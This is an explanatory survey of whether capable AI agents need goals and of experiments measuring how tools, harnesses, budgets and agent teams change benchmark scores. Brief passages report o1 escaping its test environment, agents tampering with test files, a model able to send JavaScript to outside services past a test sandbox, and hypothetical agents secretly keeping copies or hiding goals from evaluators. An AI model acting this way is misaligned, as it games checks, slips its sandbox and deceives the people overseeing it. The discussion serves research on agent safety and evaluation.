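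They argue that such predictions are enough to design experiments, which would answer one of Branwen's main points. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. A blood test comes back positive 90% of the time if one theory is true and 10% if the other is, while a scan comes back positive half the time either way. On average, the blood test gives about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, and the scan gives none. An ordinary program can calculate this from the predicted probabilities and recommend the blood test. After a laboratory adds the result to the data, the program can rank the next experiments, so the search adapts to new results even though the predictor has no preference between the theories.

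However, the predictor, the ranking program and the laboratory together form a loop that steers towards finding the right theory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having other software carry out the answers, and feeding back the results. Their design therefore supports the claim that the most intelligent component does not need goals, but it gives no example of a whole system that finishes a long task with nothing steering it.

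It is also still mostly a plan. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had applied the relevant methods only to short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than the leading models. Carlsmith warns that, because planning is so useful, training a pure predictor hard enough on text might produce planning inside it, without its designers intending this or being able to tell.

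### Goals for one task and goals that last

The premise about training is the most disputed. Soares argues that a system trained to finish long tasks will robustly pursue some targets, but not necessarily the ones its developers trained it on. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A system that had become generally good at getting round obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Soares says he gives even less argument for this claim about mistaken targets than for the link between long tasks and wanting.

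*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The episode is good evidence that a model can get past an obstacle without anyone telling it how. But o1 was working on its assigned task, so the episode doesn't show that it had any goal that would outlast the task.

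Much of the dispute is about the difference between pursuing assigned goals and having goals of one's own. Carlsmith notes that a system can be an agentic planner when given a task but have no objectives without one. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the end goals of current agents, which have freedom mainly in choosing sub-goals and carrying out plans.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a set of tests pass. The agent installs a missing library, uncovers a deeper fault and repairs that too. Another user then asks it to delete the tests. If the agent's goal covered only the repair, it deletes them. If it has a lasting goal of keeping the tests passing, it may object or secretly keep a copy. Both agents could be equally good at the repair, because only persistence during the repair helped complete it. The premises about adaptive search therefore support goals for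 single tasks, but they give no reason to think a capable agent must carry a goal from one task to the next.

The line between a task goal and a lasting goal is less clear for very long tasks. If an agent is told to run a business for ten years, its task goal would affect its behaviour in nearly the same way as a lasting goal. Training can also create habits that appear in many tasks, such as the tampering with test files that Lambert reported. That habit might reflect a lasting goal of getting tests to pass, or it might be a shortcut the agent uses whenever it can. Its behaviour in training would look the same either way.

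Drexler objects that rewards shape a system during training but play no part in its later work, so a trained system need not be seeking reward. He adds that acquiring power or resources would make a bounded service worse at its job. This is convincing where training penalises waste and overstepping, but less convincing where training checks only the final result, since an agent that oversteps and succeeds scores as well as one that stays within bounds.

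Even if high capability requires goals, it is still unclear how such a system would behave. A reviewer of Soares's essay pointed out that an AI might pursue a long-term goal but also want to act with integrity, and put integrity first whenever the two conflict, as some people do. The reviewer added that the AI's persistence might not extend to unfamiliar situations, such as a shutdown, and that developers could decline to build such systems, for instance by keeping people in the loop.

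### Is it a mistake to call AI an agent?

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent and not a tool. Margaryan argues that agency requires forethought, intention and the ability to regulate and reflect on oneself, which machines currently lack. On this view, AI is always a tool for human purposes, and calling it an agent or a collaborator blurs the difference between persons and artefacts.

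*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this objection by using a narrower concept, "functional agency". A system has functional agency if it acts towards an objective using information from its environment, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it follows fixed temperature thresholds whatever happens, while a self-driving car meets all three conditions to some degree. The paper describes this as autonomy in means, which doesn't require a system to choose its own ends or to have any inner experience. Soares's "wanting" is likewise only a description of behaviour.

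Margaryan's objection is reasonable against anyone who draws conclusions about moral responsibility or equal status with people from the word "agent". It doesn't affect the claim that adapting to obstacles helps a system finish long tasks. It also doesn't support Karnofsky, because the two use "tool" differently. A coding agent that edits files and runs tests all night is a tool in Margaryan's sense if it serves a person's purposes, but it is an agent in Karnofsky's sense because it carries out its own plans.

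### What evidence could settle the dispute

The positions make different predictions, and researchers could test several of them by comparing systems that have the same knowledge and budget.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks need adaptive search | A model does much better when it can choose each step after seeing the last result | It does as well when it must write out every step in advance |
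| The search needs a single goal-seeker | One agent outperforms a group of bounded services on long, unfamiliar tasks | The services do as well when a person or a fixed program coordinates them |
| Training for results creates lasting goals | Agents keep pursuing an old goal after the user changes the task | Agents get better at long tasks and still drop any goal on request |
| The most intelligent part can do without goals | A pure predictor with a simple program for choosing experiments makes discoveries as quickly as an agent | The predictor falls far behind, or develops goals that nobody gave it |

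Evidence about lasting goals is harder to interpret than the table suggests. An agent with such a goal might hide it during a test, so compliance is weaker evidence that an agent lacks a lasting goal than open resistance is that it has one.

As a rougher test, West (2023) asked in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* which side had been right since 2012. One commenter judged both "fairly wrong" because AI had become far more general than the tool side would have predicted, yet remained extremely non-agentic. This surprised the commenter, who had expected such general ability to require agency. The language models of that time are still good evidence that AI systems can gain broad knowledge and skill before they pursue goals to any great extent.

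The description of AI as non-agentic is now out of date, and the spread of agents since then fits Branwen's economic argument. But developers changed the tools, the training and the amount of computation over the same period, so we can't tell from the agents' success how much of it depends on goals.

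## Experiments that give or withhold tools

The simplest way to isolate what a tool adds is to run one model on the same questions with and without the tool. AI companies publish some of these comparisons when they release a model. They usually test their own models and often add several tools at once.

### Pairs of scores from 2026

Most of the pairs below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Earlier pairs come from R&D World (2026), a trade publication that collected them from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents. The pairs for the newer Fable 5.2 come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

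Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. ArXivMath takes research-level mathematics problems from the abstracts of new papers. In Chartography, models read specialised charts such as wind roses and contour maps. In BenchCAD, models are given views of an industrial part from several angles and write code that reproduces it. The score is the volume shared by the original part and the reproduction, divided by the volume they cover together. GDP.pdf uses dense professional documents, and its score is the share of grading criteria that the answers meet.

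| Test | Model | Date of report | Tools added | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | Not specified | 41.4 | 52.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | June 2026 | Web search, code | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Web search, code | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Web search, code | 60.9 | 65.0 |
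| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Not specified | 91.3 | 93.9 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Code, image cropping | 29.6 | 83.0 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Code, image cropping | 42.6 | 86.2 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Not specified | 73 | 92 |
| BenchCAD | Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Code, image cropping | 36.6 | 82.1 |
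| BenchCAD | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Code, image cropping | 43.7 | 84.3 |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Not specified | 75 | 83 |
| GDP.pdf | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Code, image cropping | 85.4 | 85.1 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added between 4 and 11 points. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a benchmark tracker, lists a larger gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 42.7% to 60.0%. The Claude models got search and code together, so we can't tell from their scores which one helped.

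The gain in mathematics is about one problem out of 49. Mythos 5.1 had little room to improve, and it may have seen some of the answers, because the problems come from June 2026 abstracts and its training data run up to the same month. A difference of a point or two can also be noise. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page in November listed Fable 5.1 at 44.8% on Chartography without tools, compared with 42.6% in September.

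The image tests show by far the largest gains, with Fable 5.1 roughly doubling its score on both Chartography and BenchCAD when given tools. The gain on Chartography shrank from 53 points for Opus 5 to 19 for Fable 5.2, but newer models also have fewer errors left to correct. If a model scores a without tools and b with them, the share of its errors that tools removed is (b − a)/(100 − a). On Chartography, that share was 76% for both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and about 70% for Fable 5.2. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 18% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Fable 5.1.

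### BrowseComp and the limits of access

Access to a tool can also add almost nothing. In April 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. A question might describe a novelist by a university subject, a home town and the plot of a minor short story, with each detail on a different website. A single search won't find the answer, so the model has to list candidates, rule them out and change its approach when a lead fails.

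OpenAI's GPT-4o scored close to zero on BrowseComp even when it could browse, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*. With browsing, it did very well on SimpleQA, an older test of basic facts, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). Browsing was enough for questions that a quick look-up could answer, but not for those where the model had to keep searching.

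Deep research, a model OpenAI trained to browse persistently, correctly answered 51.5% of the BrowseComp questions. People working within a two-hour limit answered 29.2% of the 1,255 questions they attempted, and 86.4% of those answers matched the official ones, so they were right about a quarter of the time.

Training in browsing may not explain the whole difference between GPT-4o and deep research. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored nearly 10% without browsing, well above GPT-4o's score with browsing. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a later reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), so it was probably better than GPT-4o at reasoning as well as at browsing.

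By late 2026, models answered about nine in ten of the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no scores for the models without browsing, so these figures don't show how many questions the models could answer from memory.

### How tools help

The most familiar benefit of tools is exact calculation. Without tools, a model reading a chart has to estimate a value that a short program could measure. Suppose the marks for 0 and 100 on a vertical axis lie at pixel rows 500 and 100 of the image, and the top of a bar lies at row 212. The bar's value is 100 × (500 − 212)/(500 − 100), or 72. The model still has to pick out the right bar, which is easier if it can crop and enlarge the image. It also needs a different formula if the axis is logarithmic.

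A search engine supplies information that the model lacks. Fable 5.1's training data stop in June 2026, for example, and models recall obscure facts unreliably. Search matters most on tests like BrowseComp and helps less with a mathematics problem that already contains everything needed to solve it.

Running code gives a model feedback on its own work. On BenchCAD without tools, a model has to write the whole program without seeing the shape it produces. With tools, it can run the program, look at the result and correct errors such as a hole on the wrong side. Anthropic found that extra computation raised its models' scores on this test, particularly when they could inspect intermediate results.

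Storage outside the context window helps on jobs too long to fit inside it. Codex's summaries of a full history could leave out why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced notes that carry over from one context window to the next. The model can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that its notes omit. The announcement doesn't compare scores with and without this feature, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

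### What training adds

Using a tool well is partly a separate skill from doing the task without it. On BenchCAD, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same without tools, at 37.6% and 36.6%. With the same tools, Fable 5 reached 67.5% and Opus 5 reached 82.1%.

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models to use tools. When a grader marks an attempt as successful, training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made, including when to call a tool, what input to give it and what to do with the result. OpenAI trained deep research on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python. The company reports in *Introducing deep research* that the model learned to plan a search over many steps, backtrack when necessary and react to what it found.

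A model with a limited token budget has to learn when to call a tool. If it looks up things it already knows, it may run out of tokens, and if it relies on a faulty memory, it gets the answer wrong. Either mistake makes success less likely, so training can favour calls that are likely to change the answer.

The model also has to recover when a search returns nothing useful or a program crashes. Flawless human demonstrations would contain few such failures, but a model that practises with real tools causes many itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 could make dozens of tool calls in sequence or in parallel without losing track of its task, and that it handled tool errors better.

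Knowing when to stop is harder to learn from final results alone. A model that accepts the first plausible web page will often be wrong, while one that never stops searching gives no answer. Training under a limit discourages both. But if the grader checks only the answer, a model is not penalised for searching after it has found enough evidence, as long as it stays within the limit. Developers who want it to stop sooner have to penalise the extra calls.

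This kind of training needs a reliable grader. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that software can check many answers in programming and mathematics, which makes these fields natural targets for reinforcement learning. Models may improve more slowly at using tools for work that is harder to check.

The effect of such training is difficult to separate from the effect of the tools. OpenAI reported that deep research, with browsing and Python, scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.1% for o1. The two models differed in both training and tools, so the 17.5-point gap doesn't measure the effect of either alone.

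### What tools can cost

On GDP.pdf, tools raised Fable 5's score by 4.4 points and Opus 5's by 2.1, but left Fable 5.1's almost unchanged. Fable 5.1 did better than both without tools, so tools could help it less. Tools can also distract a model, which might crop a page to enlarge one table and miss a footnote that changes what the table means.

Every tool call takes time and adds text to the context, but Anthropic found that on Chartography, letting a model crop and analyse images with code could be much more efficient than having it reason for longer without tools. This fits Lin and Xu's argument that a short program can replace a long stretch of written reasoning.

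Retrieved information may be wrong, out of date or hard to read, and a model that trusts it may abandon a correct answer. Results on OfficeQA, a test about historical US Treasury documents, suggest that the form of the information can make a large difference. On the harder questions, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 57.9% when Databricks, which created the test, had it read the pages as images. The safeguards and other differences in the set-up may account for some of the gap.

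Search can also undermine a test by leading the model to published answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam and has another model review every transcript. If the review confirms that an answer came from such a source, Anthropic marks it wrong. With better detection, Anthropic later found three more cases in the results for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model's *System Card* (2026) lowered its score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Known cheating therefore had little effect on the score, but the reviewer could still have missed answers from sources it didn't recognise.

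Restricting a web tool can take more than blocking a list of sites. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model able to open any web address could send its own JavaScript to public web services, which would run the code outside the test environment. The model could then make any web request. Anthropic responded by limiting the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for instance in search results.

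### Why the same model can still make an unfair comparison

A model's runs with and without tools may differ in more than the tools. For Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic capped both runs at 1 million tokens and did not summarise the context in either. According to hugobowne's *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens in its run with tools, and its context was summarised every 50,000. Some of its 7.9-point gain may have come from the higher token limit, so that gain can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's gain of 4.1 points.

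How much a search tool improves scores also depends on how the designers chose the questions. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected any question that leading models could already answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). They also wanted questions that a quick search would not settle, which limits how much search can help. BrowseComp's designers wanted questions that require a long search, which makes browsing far more useful. The average gain across the two tests would therefore be a poor guide to how much search helps with ordinary work.

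Withholding one tool may not remove the ability it provides. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that Anthropic says the model can build its own tools in code. If such a model loses its image-cropping tool but keeps a code interpreter, it can write a program to crop images.

During training, a model may have learned to rely on a tool, and this is the hardest problem to correct for. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, the first without a code interpreter and the second with one. The first copy scores 60% unaided. The second has learned to leave calculations to the interpreter, so it scores 50% unaided and 80% with it. Testing only the second copy suggests that the interpreter adds 30 points. But the developer could have reached 60% without an interpreter, so training and running the model with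 one added only 20 points.

Comparing a model's scores with and without tools can underestimate what tools could add if the model has had little training in using them. GPT-4o scored near zero on BrowseComp even with browsing, so browsing helped that model little, but this result would have been a poor estimate of how much browsing could help after training.

Epoch AI found a possible sign that training now favours models with tools. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it studied, apparently because of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code but no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of set-up. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

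## Experiments that change the harness, the budget or the number of agents

A new tool changes one part of a model's harness, while swapping the whole harness also changes the model's instructions, what information is kept between steps, how the software handles errors and when the run stops. Researchers have tried many such swaps, with effects ranging from almost none to a tripled score.

### The same model in different harnesses

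Models from 2024 and 2025 often scored very differently depending on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples from public leaderboards. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a harness called SWE-Agent and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Different teams built these harnesses and put different amounts of work into them, so the gaps don't show which features mattered.

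In a controlled comparison, Starace tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, with three attempts at each question. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One harness used the ReAct loop, which alternates reasoning and action. In another, the model had to write a complete plan before it could use any tool. In the third, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model played three roles, with the rater reviewing progress and asking for revisions. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

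That 28-point gap leaves out runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The ReAct harness also had a different web tool and no text editor, so tools may explain part of the difference. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% in one and 86.0% in the other. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to limit costs. This may have made the planning harnesses look more useful than they would be for a model that plans at length by itself.

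Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest, and 3 points for Opus 4.7, the largest. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku and 28 for Opus, so the stronger model depended on its harness just as much.

Dan, Da and colleagues found much smaller effects in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026). They ran three models with downloadable weights on 642 tasks from real software projects, using three harnesses. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

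| Model | Solved in mini-swe-agent (%) | Solved in Pi (%) | Solved in OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the only difference too large to attribute to chance was Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap between Pi and OpenCode. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode.

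The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, so a developer could halve token use by switching to Pi and lose at most a point or two of accuracy. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

### Dividing up the variance

Dan and colleagues also found that the task accounted for 32% of the variation between solved and failed runs, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The fit between particular models and harnesses accounted for another 0.4%, which left 65% unexplained.

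The scores in the table are enough to check the figures for model and harness. The average success rate is 93.9%. A yes-or-no result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.939 × 0.061, or about 0.057. Averaged over the harnesses, the three models solved 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5% of the tasks. The variance of those averages is about 0.0015, or 2.6% of the total. Averaged over the models, the harnesses scored 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, with a variance of about 0.00016, or 0.3% of the total.

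The model's share is small because the study compared similar models, all of which solved most of the tasks. If it had compared a model that solves 90% of tasks with one that solves 10%, the average would have been 50%, the total variance 0.25 and the variance between models 0.16, so the model would have accounted for 64% of the variance. The harness's share would likewise have been larger if one of the harnesses had been bad.

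The unexplained 65% includes both luck and differences in how well particular tasks suit particular combinations of model and harness. The calculation cannot separate the two because each combination had one counted attempt per task. Repeated runs could separate them.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a similarly designed experiment and got the opposite result. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, and found that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Applying their formula to the scores in the table above gives a ratio of only about 0.2.

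The two studies chose their models and harnesses differently, and neither shows how much harnesses matter in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which kept the variance between models low, and built their harnesses to differ. The simplest had no retries, context compression or checks, while the fullest had the model check itself at every step, detected repeated actions and could roll back to an earlier state. All three models scored between 52% and 66%, so a better harness had plenty of room to help. Dan and colleagues used harnesses that developers already work with, and most of their scores were close to the maximum. Dropping Inkling alone from their data raises the ratio from 0.2 to about 0.8.

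### Why some harnesses matter more than others

A harness can do so much of the work that the choice of model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in their own test, ComtradeBench, and reported it in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). The agent has to download every page of a table from an unreliable data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the records. In the original harness, ordinary software did nearly all of this. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader was also flawed, because it checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, but not whether the records were correct.

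Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974, and two older open models scored 0. Changing only the harness or only the grader did not reveal these differences.

Small models depend heavily on what the harness does for them. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that can run on a laptop. On 18 tasks, a model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other harnesses. One of the three was OpenCode, which works well for Kimi K3. In the other harnesses, 53 of the small model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they had at least ninety. The model had mostly abandoned the tasks or never really started them.

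Mingbird's main remedy is a verifier. When the model reports that it has finished, the harness checks the files the model was supposed to produce and continues the run if the checks fail. On a separate set of 18 tasks, switching off five of the six interventions of this kind lowered the score by 0.152, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.246. Putting the same instruction in the prompt did not make up the loss. This is better evidence than the comparison with rival harnesses because it compares Mingbird with a reduced version of itself. Wang and Huang designed Mingbird and may have chosen tasks that suit it better than its rivals.

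Together with the GAIA results, these experiments suggest that a harness helps most when it does something the model does not reliably do for itself. For a small model, that can be as basic as checking that a file exists. Opus 4.7 needed little help on easy questions but benefited from a planning structure on hard ones. The model's familiarity with the harness also matters, as Nvidia's experiment with the Codex harness showed.

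### Whether the ranking of models survives

For someone choosing between models, a harness effect matters mainly if it changes which model comes out ahead. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this with 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 harnesses, spread over nine benchmarks. They estimated how closely two harnesses would agree about the models if both used the same n tasks:

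agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + H + E/n)

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. T is the variance due to different models being good at different tasks, H is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and E is the remaining variance. An agreement of 1 means both harnesses show the same differences between models, and a value near 0 means the differences under one harness are almost unrelated to those under the other.

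Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on real websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and many combinations of model and harness were missing. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Agreement does seem to differ between the two benchmarks, but it is unclear by how much.

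Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem. If M is 1 and H is 4, the terms divided by n shrink toward zero as n grows, and the agreement approaches 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, again on a scale from 0 to 1. For Online-Mind2Web, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise that reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helps much more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

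The same leaderboards rank particular pairs of model and harness with very high reliability (0.935 to 0.994). A company can therefore trust the ranking if it plans to use a model in the tested harness, but has less reason to trust it if it plans to use its own harness.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two very different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who completed the same level. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses a plain harness so that every company's models face the same conditions.

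In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness discarding information from earlier in the game. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

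OpenAI changed both settings to match the ones it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The new harness kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and, when the history grew too long, summarised the old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two changes. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

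ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses when the model came out in September. Its best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the games it solved in both, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted harness.

OpenAI's announcement compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used a different harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, which accounts for 55 points of the 92-point difference. Moving Astra to the adapted harness added the other 37. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore understates the model's contribution.

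The gap remained in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100.00% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. In the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who gives Claude's score as 79%. Claude therefore leads in the standard harness, although it trails on the results page.

Both harnesses are reasonable. The standard one tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down and carry forward, which ARC Prize thinks a general AI should be able to do. The adapted one is closer to how people use the model. It is also closer in one respect to the human test, since people playing these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

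### More reasoning and longer runs

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The costs are for the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Adapted harness: score | Adapted harness: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
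| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The value of extra reasoning depended on the harness. In the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score and cut the cost by almost a third. The cost probably fell because more thinking before each move meant fewer moves, and every move requires another call to the model. In the adapted harness, the score was already close to 100% without any reasoning effort, so more effort could add little, though it still lowered the cost. Oddly, low effort did worse than none in the standard harness, and a single run at each setting would not be enough to explain why.

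Longer runs help only if an agent has something useful left to do. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, each agent had 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit in 78 of its 642 runs, but in 65 of those the code it had written already passed. If more time had let it pass the other 13, its score would have risen by only two points. The small model that Wang and Huang tested in different harnesses stopped with nearly all of its time left, so a bigger budget would not have helped it without a harness that made it continue.

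Records of ordinary runs can be misleading about the effect of a bigger budget. In the comparison by Dan and colleagues, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the typical successful run by the same model in the same harness. Agents work longer on hard tasks and also fail them more often, so this difference doesn't show that extra tokens cause failure. To measure the benefit of a bigger budget, researchers have to run the same tasks with different limits.

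### Repeated attempts and the need for a verifier

A developer can start several runs and keep the best result instead of extending one run. OpenAI reports the effect on SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%.

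Sol gained much less from repeated attempts than it would have if it had the same chance of solving every task. If that chance were 55.9%, four independent attempts would all fail about 4% of the time (0.441⁴), so Sol would have solved about 96% of the tasks. It actually failed all four attempts on 31% of them. Most of those tasks must have been far harder for it than average, and some may have been beyond its ability, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. METR's tests of a GPT-5 agent showed a similar split between easier and much harder tasks.

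A score for "within four attempts" also applies in practice only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. In a benchmark, the grader does this. A developer who picks one of Astra's four answers at random has an 88.0% chance of getting a correct one, the same as with a single attempt. An accurate test suite or proof checker can recover most of the difference, but one that sometimes accepts wrong answers is more likely to accept one as the number of attempts grows.

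A good verifier also reduces the number of attempts, because the agent can stop at the first one that passes. Astra would need a second attempt on 12% of the tasks, so with a limit of four attempts it would average at most 1.4 per task. Sol would average more than two and still solve fewer tasks.

Checking also helps within a single run. Dan and colleagues found that runs in which the agent tested its code after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, controlling for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. This correlation may not be causal, since an agent close to a solution may be more likely to run the tests. The Mingbird experiment, which switched its checks on and off, gives firmer evidence that checking improves the result.

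### One agent or several

A harness can also divide a task among several agents. They may all run the same model, but each has its own instructions and context. Researchers at Google and MIT compared single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. Both had the same tools and token budgets. In some teams the agents worked independently, in others they answered to a coordinator, and in others they talked to one another as equals. Some teams mixed these arrangements.

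The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On web research, teams of equals gained about 9%, and teams with a coordinator gained almost nothing. On a planning test based on the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. These are relative changes, so a rise from 30 to 54 points is an 80% gain.

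Financial questions are easy to divide. One agent can study a company's revenue while another independently studies its costs. In the planning test, each step changes which materials are available for the next, so the agents have to message one another to keep track of the current situation. With a fixed budget, those messages leave fewer tokens for working on the problem.

Teams can also spread mistakes. In the same study, errors grew about 17-fold relative to a single agent when the agents worked independently, and about fourfold when a coordinator could check their work. Using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because there were fewer failures left to fix and the team still had to use tokens on messages.

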